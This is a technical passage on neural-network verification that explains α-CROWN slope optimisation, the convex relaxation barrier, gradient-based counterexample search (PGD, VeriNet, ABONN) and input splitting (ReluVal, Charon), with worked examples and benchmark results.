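Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, built a verifier around this idea, and researchers now call the method α-CROWN. To raise a lower bound on the margin, it works as follows:

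1. Choose starting slopes with a quick rule and back-substitute from the margin to the inputs. The result is a linear expression in the inputs whose coefficients depend on the slopes.
2. Evaluate the expression at the worst corner of the input box, where each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its highest.
3. Differentiate this value with respect to every α. The software that engineers use to train networks does this automatically.
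4. Move every α a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
5. Clip any α that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest end.
6. Keep the best bound so far, and repeat until it proves the property, stops improving or the allowed number of steps runs out.

For property B, back-substitution replaces h2 with its lower line, α(y − x), and leaves h1 = x and h3 = y as they are. The expression is

α(y − x) + 0.25x − 0.25y + 0.1 = (α − 0.25)(y − x) + 0.1.

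Since y − x can be anything from −1 to 1, the value at the worst corner is

lower bound = 0.1 − |α − 0.25|.

At α = 0.5, the worst corner is x = 1 and y = 0. The expression there equals 0.35 − α, so its derivative is −1 and the ascent lowers α. With steps of 0.05, it proceeds like this:

| α | Lower bound on the second output |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0 |
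| 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |

Property B requires a positive output, so the bound of 0 at α = 0.35 does not prove it, but the next step does, without splitting the problem. At α = 0.25 the bound equals the true minimum, because the lower line for h2 cancels the terms 0.25x − 0.25y and the bound no longer depends on the inputs.

The starting slope affects only how many steps the ascent needs to prove the property. It also needs four steps from DeepPoly's choice of 0, but fourteen from CROWN's choice of 1.

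The step size matters more. The bound peaks at α = 0.25, where its derivative jumps from 1 to −1. Another step from there moves α to 0.2 or 0.3 and the bound falls back to 0.05, so the verifier keeps the best value it has found. With steps of 0.5, α would alternate between 0.5 and 0 forever and the bound would stay at −0.15.

### When the slopes make no difference

The same procedure does not tighten the bound for property A (first output at most 1). The margin is 1 − h1 − h2. Because h2 has a negative weight, the lower bound on the margin uses the upper line for h2, which has no adjustable slope. The derivative with respect to α is therefore zero, so α does not change and the upper bound on the first output stays at 3/2.

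*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) states the general rule that a neuron has a free slope only if it is unstable and its weight in the expression is not negative. In a deeper network, slopes can still affect an upper line indirectly, by narrowing the interval [l, u] over which the verifier draws it. Narrowing the interval cannot help here, because the interval for y − x is already exact.

### The linear program behind the slopes

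An alternative is to replace the single lower line for each unstable ReLU with the whole triangle around it and use an LP solver. For property B, the solver would minimise h2 + 0.25x − 0.25y + 0.1 subject to h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ y − x and h2 ≤ (y − x + 1)/2. The minimum, at x = y and h2 = 0, is 0.1, the same value that the best slope gave.

This follows from LP duality. Every LP has a dual, which is the problem of finding non-negative weights for the constraints so that their weighted sum gives the best bound. Suppose we give h2 ≥ 0 the weight 1 − α and h2 ≥ y − x the weight α. Their weighted sum is h2 ≥ α(y − x), which is the lower line with slope α. So choosing a slope means choosing weights in the dual. Any choice gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the LP's optimum.

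Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) worked out this connection in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They describe methods with fixed slopes, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, as greedy ways of solving the LP, since a simple rule picks the weights layer by layer. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that optimal slopes can give the same bound as an LP solver if the intervals of the hidden neurons stay fixed.

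### The convex relaxation barrier

The connection also limits how much adjusting the slopes can tighten the bounds. Salman and colleagues consider every method that encloses each activation function separately in a convex shape (one without dents) over the neuron's interval. No such method gives tighter bounds than using the tightest convex shape, which for a ReLU is the triangle. They also prove that the dual of the exact problem gives no better bound than the dual of the relaxed one. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to Neurify, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly.

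This limit affects Property A. Even with the full triangle, an LP solver gives an upper bound of 3/2 on the first output, because x = y = 1 and h2 = 1/2 satisfy all the constraints.

To see how much the barrier matters on trained networks, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds it allows by solving LPs for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, then for the final margins. They used a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran a fast method by Wong and Kolter that sets the slopes by a rule, and an exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem.

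One experiment estimated the robust error of networks that read handwritten digits. This is the share of test images that a network gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by a small enough change to the pixels. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper limit. These results are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Exact solver, lower limit | Exact solver, upper limit | Best LP, upper limit | Slopes set by rule, upper limit |
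|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the normally trained network, the best LP closed about 40% of the gap between the rule-based slopes and the exact solver's upper limit. The exact solver could still prove robustness for about 13% of the images where the LP could not. The remaining gap was twice as large on the network trained on adversarial examples (images altered to fool it). The barrier made little difference for the last network, which was trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds to make it easier to verify.

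Another experiment compared the largest pixel change that each method could certify with the smallest change for which a gradient search found a counterexample. For digits, the smallest change with a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified change on networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times on networks trained for provable robustness. For colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the largest certified change on all the networks. These comparisons used only ten images from each dataset, and part of the gap may come from counterexamples that the search missed.

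A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting the problem or by adding constraints that link several neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. But the barrier is still a practical concern, and Shmuel and Katz cite it as the reason bounding neurons one at a time may be too imprecise.

### Optimising the hidden bounds as well

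Most LP-based verifiers of the time did not reach the barrier, because they computed the hidden neurons' intervals with a faster method, kept them fixed and used the LP only for the output. α-CROWN can beat such an LP because the slopes in early layers also affect the intervals in later ones. The gradient includes this effect, so gradient ascent can raise the output bound by tightening a hidden neuron's interval. An LP solver cannot treat l and u as variables in this way, because the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) is not linear in them.

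A small extension of the running network shows the effect. Let s be its second output, add a neuron h4 = ReLU(s), and ask whether s − h4 + 0.1 is always positive. Since s is never below 0.1, h4 always equals s and the new output is always 0.1. But with α = 0.5 for h2, the interval for s is [−0.15, 0.85], so h4 looks unstable. Its upper line is 0.85(s + 0.15), which gives

s − h4 + 0.1 ≥ 0.15s − 0.0275.

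Back-substitution with the same slope only shows that s ≥ −0.15, so its bound is −0.05. An LP solver, using the triangle around h2, finds that s ≥ 0.1 and gets −0.0125. This is better, but it still does not prove the property, because the upper line for h4 reflects the old interval. Each step of the ascent redraws that line:

| α | Lower bound on s | Back-substitution | LP on the same intervals |
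|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.0125 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After two steps, back-substitution proves the property, which the LP on the original intervals could not do. A new LP on the improved intervals would be slightly tighter still. After three steps, h4 is stable and both methods are exact.

Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern in a test of up to 200 steps. The LP on the initial intervals gave a much tighter bound than the starting slopes. The optimised slopes quickly gave a tighter bound than that LP, and a new LP on the optimised intervals was slightly tighter still. These results do not break the convex relaxation barrier, because even the best slopes can at most match the bound that an LP would give for each hidden neuron, and Salman and colleagues had solved an LP for every one.

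Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes. With one hidden layer, the bound at each corner is a linear function of the slopes. The overall bound is the lowest of these functions, so it is concave and has no lower peaks where the ascent could get stuck. The bound for property B, 0.1 − |α − 0.25|, is an example. With more layers, the slopes of different layers multiply one another and the intervals also change with the slopes, so this argument no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the global optimum. The bound is then looser, and the verifier may have to split the problem more often.

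### How much faster this made verification

Xu and colleagues tested their verifier on three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs. The networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, had between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLU neurons. For each problem, a verifier had one hour to prove that no allowed change to an image would make the network choose one particular wrong label. The baseline was BaBSR, which splits neurons and bounds each subproblem with an LP. The new verifier chose which neuron to split by a similar rule, and could process hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

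They also tested the two changes separately. The average times in seconds were:

| Problems | LP (BaBSR) | Unoptimised slopes, in batches | Optimised slopes, one split at a time | Optimised slopes, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

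With unoptimised slopes, the bounds were so loose that the verifier was slightly slower than the LP-based one, even though it processed subproblems in batches on parallel hardware. Optimising the slopes made it 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR, and adding batching raised this to 4.5 to 44 times. The share of Deep problems that timed out fell from 54% to 1.6%.

The gain came mainly from cheaper bounds. On the easy problems, the new verifier went through 2,589 branches on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, but it spent about 5 milliseconds on each instead of 0.9 seconds. One likely reason for the extra branches is that its bounds ignored some of the information in the split constraints, which an LP uses in full. (β-CROWN later added this information through multipliers.)

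A rival method also computed fast bounds on a graphics processor, but it tightened them by solving a different optimisation problem instead of using gradient ascent on slopes. It took 628 seconds on the hard Base problems, about the same as α-CROWN, but was slower than α-CROWN on the Deep network, at 230 seconds.

These experiments date from 2020, and α-CROWN is now part of a larger verifier, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition. LP solvers are still slower. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tried one on a related task, tightening bounds with extra linear constraints. Even when limited to ten iterations, the solver took 2.47 seconds per round, while their own method took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor and gave about equally accurate bounds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the bounds from optimised slopes as "competitive with LP relaxations".

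### Where verifiers spend their gradient steps

Each gradient step requires repeating the back-substitution and calculating the derivatives, so a verifier needs a limit on the number of steps for each subproblem. Xu and colleagues allowed 100 steps for the original problem and 10 for each subproblem after a split. Their verifier stopped sooner if the bound became positive or no longer improved.

The choice of which bounds to optimise has a larger effect on the amount of computation. For an ACAS Xu network, back-substituting a single margin takes about 15,000 multiplications per step, while bounding every hidden neuron as well takes 4.5 million. The ratio, 300, equals the number of hidden neurons in the network, and image networks have many more.

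Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN optimises the hidden and final bounds jointly by gradient ascent. In theory, β-CROWN could repeat this for the hidden layers in every subproblem, but Zhou and colleagues say existing verifiers optimise those layers only at the start because the extra computation would far outweigh the benefit. Their own method, which α,β-CROWN used in the 2025 competition, updates the hidden bounds after each split with little computation and without a full pass through the network. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the optimised intervals to an exact solver.

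Shmuel and Katz follow a similar plan in Marabou, another verifier. They run a slow tightening method once, before the first split, and use plain DeepPoly after that because repeating the slow method would take too long. On dozens of easy problems, Marabou was faster without running the slow method at all.

Akinwande and colleagues use the same kind of optimisation to tighten bounds on the equations of motion of a vehicle or machine steered by a network. These equations are often non-linear, so the verifier encloses them between linear bounds too. Here the slopes can take any value, because the verifier then shifts the lower bound down until it lies below the function everywhere in the region, and shifts the upper bound up until it lies above. Gradient steps can therefore tighten the bounds without clipping the slopes, and the bounds remain sound.

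## Searching for a counterexample by gradient descent

When the bounds allow a negative margin, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose. Tightening the bounds cannot prove a false property, so verifiers also search for a counterexample. They use the gradient to adjust the inputs of the real network, much as the previous section used it to adjust the slopes of a relaxation.

### Projected gradient descent

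The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats the margin as a loss, the quantity to be lowered:

1. Choose a starting input in the allowed set, often at random.
2. Run the network on it and compute the margin. If the margin fails the test, stop, because this input is a counterexample.
3. Differentiate the margin with respect to the inputs.
4. Move the inputs a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
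5. Clip any input that has left its range back to the nearest end. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin stops falling or the steps run out, then restart from another input, up to a fixed number of restarts.

Many versions keep only the sign of each derivative, so that every input moves by the same amount.

Properties A and B of the running network are both true, so we need a false one to see the search succeed. Let property C require the second output to be below 0.8. The margin is 0.8 minus that output, and the property fails because the output reaches 0.85 at x = 0 and y = 1. Whenever y is larger than x, the output is 0.75(y − x) + 0.1. With a step size of 0.2, each step therefore lowers x by 0.15 and raises y by 0.15:

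| Step | x | y | Second output | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The second step would have taken y to 1.1, so the search clips it to 1 and finds a counterexample.

A search that starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.3 fails. When x is larger than y, the output is 0.25(x − y) + 0.1, so the descent pushes x up and y down until it reaches x = 1 and y = 0. The output there is only 0.35, and every small allowed move lowers it, so the point is a local minimum of the margin. Every start with x larger than y ends there, so one random start fails half the time, and ten random starts all fail about once in a thousand tries. Nobody knows these odds in advance for a real network, so the number of restarts is a guess.

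A counterexample found by the search shows that the property is false even if the verifier's bounds contain bugs, because the search uses only the real network. Failing to find one does not prove that the property is true. On property B, which is true, the search moves towards the line x = y, where the output is 0.1, and never finds a lower value. A search on a false property can look the same if it gets stuck in a local minimum.

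### VeriNet's local search

Random restarts don't use the symbolic bounds that the verifier has already computed. These bounds show where the margin might be low, and Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier, VeriNet, uses them to choose where gradient descent starts.

VeriNet first computes symbolic bounds on the outputs. For each wrong class, it then uses an LP solver to check whether any input in the allowed ranges makes the upper bound on that class's score minus the right class's score at least zero. The bounds are expressions in the inputs alone, so the LP needs no variables for the hidden neurons. If no input meets this condition for any wrong class, the network is robust. If the solver rules out only some of the wrong classes, VeriNet ignores those classes in all later subproblems.

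When the solver returns an input, VeriNet runs the real network on it. If the correct class still has the highest score, the input is a spurious counterexample, and VeriNet starts gradient descent from it. The loss is the correct class's score minus the incorrect class's score. VeriNet clips and tests the input after every step, and it stops searching after a set number of steps or when the loss changes by less than a given fraction. If every search fails, VeriNet splits a neuron that has a large effect on the output bounds and repeats the procedure on both halves.

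Property C shows why the candidate is a good place to start the descent. The upper line for h2 bounds the second output by 0.25(y − x) + 0.6, which reaches 0.8 only if y − x is at least 0.8. Suppose the solver returns x = 0.1 and y = 0.9. The real output there is 0.7, so the candidate is spurious, but a single step with clipping moves it to x = 0 and y = 1. Every candidate the LP allows has y larger than x, so the descent never starts in the half of the square where it gets stuck.

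Each split adds a constraint to the LP, which can then return a different candidate. VeriNet clips the candidate only to the original input ranges, so the descent may leave the subproblem it started in. A counterexample found outside that subproblem still refutes the property, which must hold over the whole input set.

### How well VeriNet's search worked

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet in 2020 on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each pixel could change by up to a fixed amount, apparently on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. Each problem had a time limit of one hour.

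The first experiment used three fully connected digit-recognition networks, with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU neurons, and input changes of up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15. Of the 1,350 problems, the tools proved robustness for 810 and found a counterexample for 453. Both VeriNet and its rival Neurify timed out on 81. Henriksen and Lomuscio excluded the other six because Neurify kept running past the one-hour limit.

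VeriNet found each of the 453 counterexamples in less than a second and had to split a neuron for only one of them. Neurify timed out on several. If each timeout is counted as an hour, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster in total on these problems. (Henriksen's 2019 thesis on the same tool gives 3,977.5 as a lower bound.) Almost all of this gain must come from the local search, because VeriNet split so rarely. But a single timeout adds as much to the total as 3,600 one-second runs, so a few hard cases largely determine the figure. VeriNet may also have missed counterexamples in some of the 81 unsettled problems.

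The search cannot help when the network is robust, but VeriNet was still about ten times faster on most of the robust cases that needed splitting. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this speedup to VeriNet's choice of neurons.

The second experiment used a convolutional digit network with 4,804 ReLU neurons and 50 images for each size of change:

| Largest change | VeriNet: robust | VeriNet: counterexample | VeriNet: undecided | Neurify: robust | Neurify: counterexample | Neurify: undecided |
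|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 | 37 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 43 | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| 15 | 0 | 19 | 31 | 0 | 12 | 38 |

VeriNet found 29 counterexamples in all, and Neurify found 20. The comparison is not entirely fair to Neurify's search, because Neurify did not split on the convolutional layers and stopped once it had nothing left to split. Henriksen and Lomuscio had also found a bug in how Neurify handled convolutional networks and fixed it as best they could.

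The third network, for colour photographs, had 56,384 ReLU neurons in seven convolutional layers and classified 85.56% of the test images correctly. Neither Neurify nor Marabou could handle it. VeriNet's results, again on 50 images per size, were:

| Largest change | Robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
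| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

In both tables, the number of undecided cases peaks at a medium size of change. Small changes keep the bounds tight enough for a proof, and large ones make counterexamples common enough for the search to find, but at medium sizes both methods often fail. When the largest change to a photograph rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of proofs fell from 37 to none, while the number of counterexamples rose only from 9 to 13. Most of these images remained undecided even with an hour for each.

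The evaluation ended with two smaller comparisons. Marabou did worse than VeriNet and Neurify on the smallest digit network, even for small changes. On sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, VeriNet proved robustness for more images than DeepPoly, most likely because its lines were tighter. DeepPoly does not look for counterexamples, so this comparison does not measure the effect of VeriNet's search.

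### Flat and masked gradients

Gradient descent cannot move from a point where the gradient is zero, and a ReLU network can have zero gradient over most of its input set. An example is f = ReLU(x + y − 1.8), with x and y between 0 and 1, and the property that f is at most 0.1. The counterexamples fill a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), where x + y exceeds 1.9. Wherever x + y is below 1.8, which is 98% of the square, the neuron is inactive and both f and its gradient are 0, so the search never leaves its starting point. If the search is run from a hundred random starting points, there is about a 13% chance that all of them fall in this flat region.

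With more inputs, restarts become very unlikely to find a point with a non-zero gradient. For ten inputs and f = ReLU(sum of the inputs − 9.8), the gradient is non-zero on only about 3 parts in 10^14 of the input set.

The relaxation has no such flat region. In the two-input case the pre-activation lies between −1.8 and 0.2, so the upper line is 0.1(x + y), which rises towards the corner (1, 1) from everywhere in the square and reaches its maximum of 0.2 there. The verifier runs the network at that corner and gets f = 0.2, so the corner is a true counterexample, found without any gradient steps. The ten-input case works the same way, with an upper line of 0.02 times the sum of the inputs.

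Whether gradient descent succeeds can depend on which point the verifier takes from the relaxation. An LP like VeriNet's can return any input at which the upper bound is high enough, which here is any input with x + y of at least 1. The solver could return x = 1 and y = 0.1, where f is 0 and the descent would be stuck again. The input at which the bound is worst is a safer choice. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) searches for counterexamples this way, running the network on the inputs that attain the lower bound on the margin. Finding these inputs takes almost no extra computation, because evaluating a linear bound over a box already identifies the worst corner. That corner can still be spurious, as it was for property A.

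Training can also mask the gradient, which leaves the counterexamples in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. Suppose a network turns its score z into a probability with a sigmoid. Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by 20 changes no label, but where z was 1, the slope of the probability with respect to the original z drops from about 0.2 to about 0.00000004, so a search that follows the probability barely moves. VeriNet avoids this problem by using the raw scores, but training can also produce a network whose raw-score gradients do not lead the search to a counterexample.

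*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes an attack that optimises directly over the network's linear regions instead of relying on gradients. Croce and Hein argue that this makes the attack less susceptible to defences that work by altering how the network's function behaves.

### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to hide counterexamples on purpose. They wanted to catch verifiers that claim false proofs, and for that they needed properties they knew to be false but that no quick attack could refute. (An attack is any fast search for a counterexample, such as PGD.)

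Twenty-six small networks with 10, 25 or 75 inputs were trained to contain 260 planted counterexamples in total, each near the edge of its allowed region. One part of the training loss pushed the network to give the wrong class a lead of only 0.01 at the planted point, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. The other part trained the network to give the right answer on the inputs that projected gradient descent found, including those from the previous 300 rounds of training.

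They then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In one network whose inputs could change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a planted counterexample to an input with the right label was 0.00026, so a search can easily step over the region that contains the counterexample.

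Complete verifiers found only a few of them within a time limit of 100 seconds. Judging from the published averages, α,β-CROWN found 10 of the 206 when it split neurons and 7 when it split the input region, while PyRAT found none. Verifiers therefore succeeded in some cases where very long attacks had failed. But some verifiers also run attacks of their own, so splitting may not account for all of these successes.

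These networks are artificial, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces such well-hidden counterexamples. The annual competition now includes a set of 60 problems built on the same idea.

### When to search

The simplest policy is to search once, before computing any bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this goes. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD first, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It never splits the problem. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, which does:

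| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |
| Benchmarks entered | 17 | 24 |

On a machine without a graphics processor, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. It also found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Most of the false properties in the competition are therefore easy to refute. PGD may have missed some of the 175 extra counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but part of the difference comes from the benchmarks that SuperSimple did not enter.

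Searching first wastes computation if the property is true, as it was for 63% of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled. A long attack can also take a lot of computation, since 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps require five million gradients for one property. Agate, another 2026 entrant, runs the attack and computes the bounds in parallel instead, although a bug in how it reported counterexamples spoiled its results. A failed search can also guide the next split, as it does in Charon, a tool by Anderson and colleagues.

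The opposite policy is to keep searching while the verifier splits the problem. VeriNet does this with a new candidate for each subproblem. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead runs a gradient attack repeatedly for each property, with different settings. There is little evidence that searching in every subproblem helps. In its first experiment, VeriNet found all but one of the 453 counterexamples before any split. Later searches matter more when the first search fails, as it must have done for any false property among the undecided convolutional cases.

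Several tools also try to refute a property as early as possible by choosing the next subproblem according to how likely it is to contain a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list one of them, ACT, whose developers cite "eager falsification" and tree search among their influences. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea most directly, with a tool called ABONN.

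Plain branch and bound works through the subproblems in the order in which it created them. ABONN gives each unsettled one a score:

score = λ × (depth / number of neurons) + (1 − λ) × (lower bound / lowest bound).

The depth is the number of splits so far. A deep subproblem has tighter bounds, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. The second term is largest for the subproblem with the most negative bound. ABONN mostly follows the branch with the highest score, but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, in case the scores are wrong. It tests the candidate that comes with each bound and does not run gradient descent.

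Fukuda and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best and concluded that both terms matter. But the bound term must have nearly all the influence in practice. Their smallest network has 512 neurons, so even after 20 splits the depth term contributes only 0.02, while the bound term can contribute up to 0.5.

They compared ABONN with plain branch and bound and with α,β-CROWN on 552 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The numbers solved were:

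| Network | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 neurons | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Digits, 1,024 neurons | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| Photographs, 4,852 neurons | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| Photographs, 6,244 neurons | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| Photographs, 6,756 neurons | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

On the photographs, ABONN solved 248 problems, compared with 76 for plain branch and bound, which used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. On the digits it solved slightly fewer. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence, because α,β-CROWN relies on a graphics processor for much of its speed and the paper mentions only an eight-core machine. For the speed-up on photographs, the abstract gives a maximum of 24.7 times, but the main text gives a range of 20 to 80 times.

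The order of the subproblems should matter only for false properties, because a proof has to cover all of them. As expected, ABONN was faster at finding counterexamples on the smaller digit network and about equally fast at proofs. On the largest photograph network, it was faster at proofs too. Fukuda and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the new order led to better choices of neurons to split.

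## Splitting the input region

When the bounds cannot prove a property and the search finds no counterexample, the verifier divides the problem. The most direct way is to halve the range of one input, which splits the input box in two, and repeat the loop on each smaller box.

### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

On the running network, two rounds of cuts prove property B (second output positive) without any adjustment of the slopes. With a relaxation slope of 0 or 1/2, the lower bound over the full square was −0.15. Halving both inputs gives four squares of width 1/2. In two of them y − x never changes sign, so h2 is stable and the bounds are exact. The other two lie on the diagonal x = y. On a diagonal square of width h, y − x runs from −h to h, and the lowest value that the bounds allow for the second output is

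0.1 − h/4.

This is −0.025 at h = 1/2 and 0.0375 at h = 1/4. Halving both input ranges again in the two diagonal squares therefore completes the proof, which covers the region with ten squares.

The cuts make h2 stable in some squares and bring its two lines closer together in the others. In a deeper network, both effects carry over to later layers. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) count this as an advantage over splitting neurons, because a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the intervals in every layer, while splitting a neuron may not help the layers before it.

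*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduced ReluVal, proves that enough cuts make even plain interval arithmetic as precise as one likes. If the verifier divides each input's range into N equal pieces, the computed output range is too wide by at most

2Lw/N,

where w is the width of the input box and L limits how fast the computed output range widens as the box does. Doubling N halves this error. But a network with d inputs then needs N^d boxes. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

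A real verifier needs far fewer, because it splits only the boxes it has not yet settled. Even so, halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds usually changes the bounds very little. Bunel and colleagues add that in a large network the inputs are only a small share of the possible places to split, since a verifier can also split on any unstable neuron. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for high-dimensional inputs and considers only neuron splits.

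Input splitting is still used when a network has few inputs. Akinwande and colleagues, who verify machines controlled by a neural network, split the range of one coordinate of the machine's state at a time and combine these splits with neuron splits.

### Choosing the input to cut

The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range. This works poorly when the inputs have different units, because a distance of 300 feet can't be compared directly with an angle of 0.12 radians. The rule also ignores how strongly each input affects the output.

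ReluVal uses gradients to take this into account. The gradient varies over the box, so ReluVal bounds it:

1. Start from the weights of the output layer and work backwards through the network.
2. At each ReLU, multiply by its slope, which is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one.
3. Multiply by each layer's weights using interval arithmetic. The result is an interval for the output's derivative with respect to each input.
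4. Take the largest absolute value in each interval and multiply it by the width of that input's range.
5. Halve the range of the input with the largest product.

The product estimates how far the input can move the output, so the input's units no longer matter. For the second output of the running network, the derivative lies in [−0.75, 0.25] for x and in [−0.25, 0.75] for y. Both products are 0.75 on the full square, so the rule has to break a tie. If it cuts x first, the product for x falls to 0.375 and y is next. (ReluVal's published pseudocode uses only the upper end of each interval. It would give x a product of 0.25 and so underrate its influence.)

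ReluVal also uses the same intervals to avoid some splits. If the derivative with respect to an input is always positive or always negative over the box, the output is highest at one end of that input's range and lowest at the other, so ReluVal only needs to check those two values.

Bunel and colleagues test each cut instead of estimating its effect. For each input, their method computes a quick lower bound on the margin for each half and keeps the lower of the two. It then cuts the input for which this bound is highest. This takes two bound calculations per input, or 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an image of a handwritten digit, whereas ReluVal needs a single backward pass regardless of the number of inputs.

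### ReluVal against Reluplex

The 2018 evaluation used the ten ACAS Xu properties from Katz and colleagues' work on Reluplex and five new ones. These are the total times in seconds for some of them:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | more than 443,560 | 14,603 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 |
| 7 | 1 | more than 86,400 | 9,240 |
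| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 |

ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties and settled some on which Reluplex had timed out. The abstract reports an average speedup of 200 times, but this figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. The median speedup is 107 times. In total, ReluVal took about 49 hours and Reluplex at least 420, a ratio of only 8.5, because property 2 alone accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's time. ReluVal also divides its boxes among several processor cores, which may explain part of the speedup.

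Most of the speed came from symbolic intervals, which reduced running time by up to 99.99% compared with plain intervals. Using gradients to choose which input to split, instead of following a fixed order, reduced the average number of successive splits by only 11% but the running time by up to 96%, because each further level of splits can double the number of boxes. The monotonicity shortcut reduced running time by another 17%.

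Input splitting can also find counterexamples, because ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of each box. In an evaluation on 40 false ACAS Xu properties, ReluVal refuted all of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient search, refuted 6 with 10 starting points and 24 with 50 starting points.

If the verifier keeps splitting the input region after it finds the first counterexample, it can locate where the property fails. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces and showed that every counterexample lay above 6,402.

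The results on images were weaker. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by up to 1, and for 721 when it could change by up to 2. The share fell quickly towards zero as the allowed change grew to 5. ReluVal's successor, Neurify, splits neurons instead of the input region.

### Charon's learned choices

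Charon, the 2019 tool by Anderson and colleagues, can learn from a failed search because projected gradient descent always returns the input with the lowest margin it has found, even if that margin is positive. A margin close to zero suggests that the proof will need a precise abstraction, and the location of the point suggests where to cut. Charon handles each box as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample and stop if there is one.
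2. Use the best point to choose an abstraction, either intervals or zonotopes, and the number of separate pieces it may consist of.
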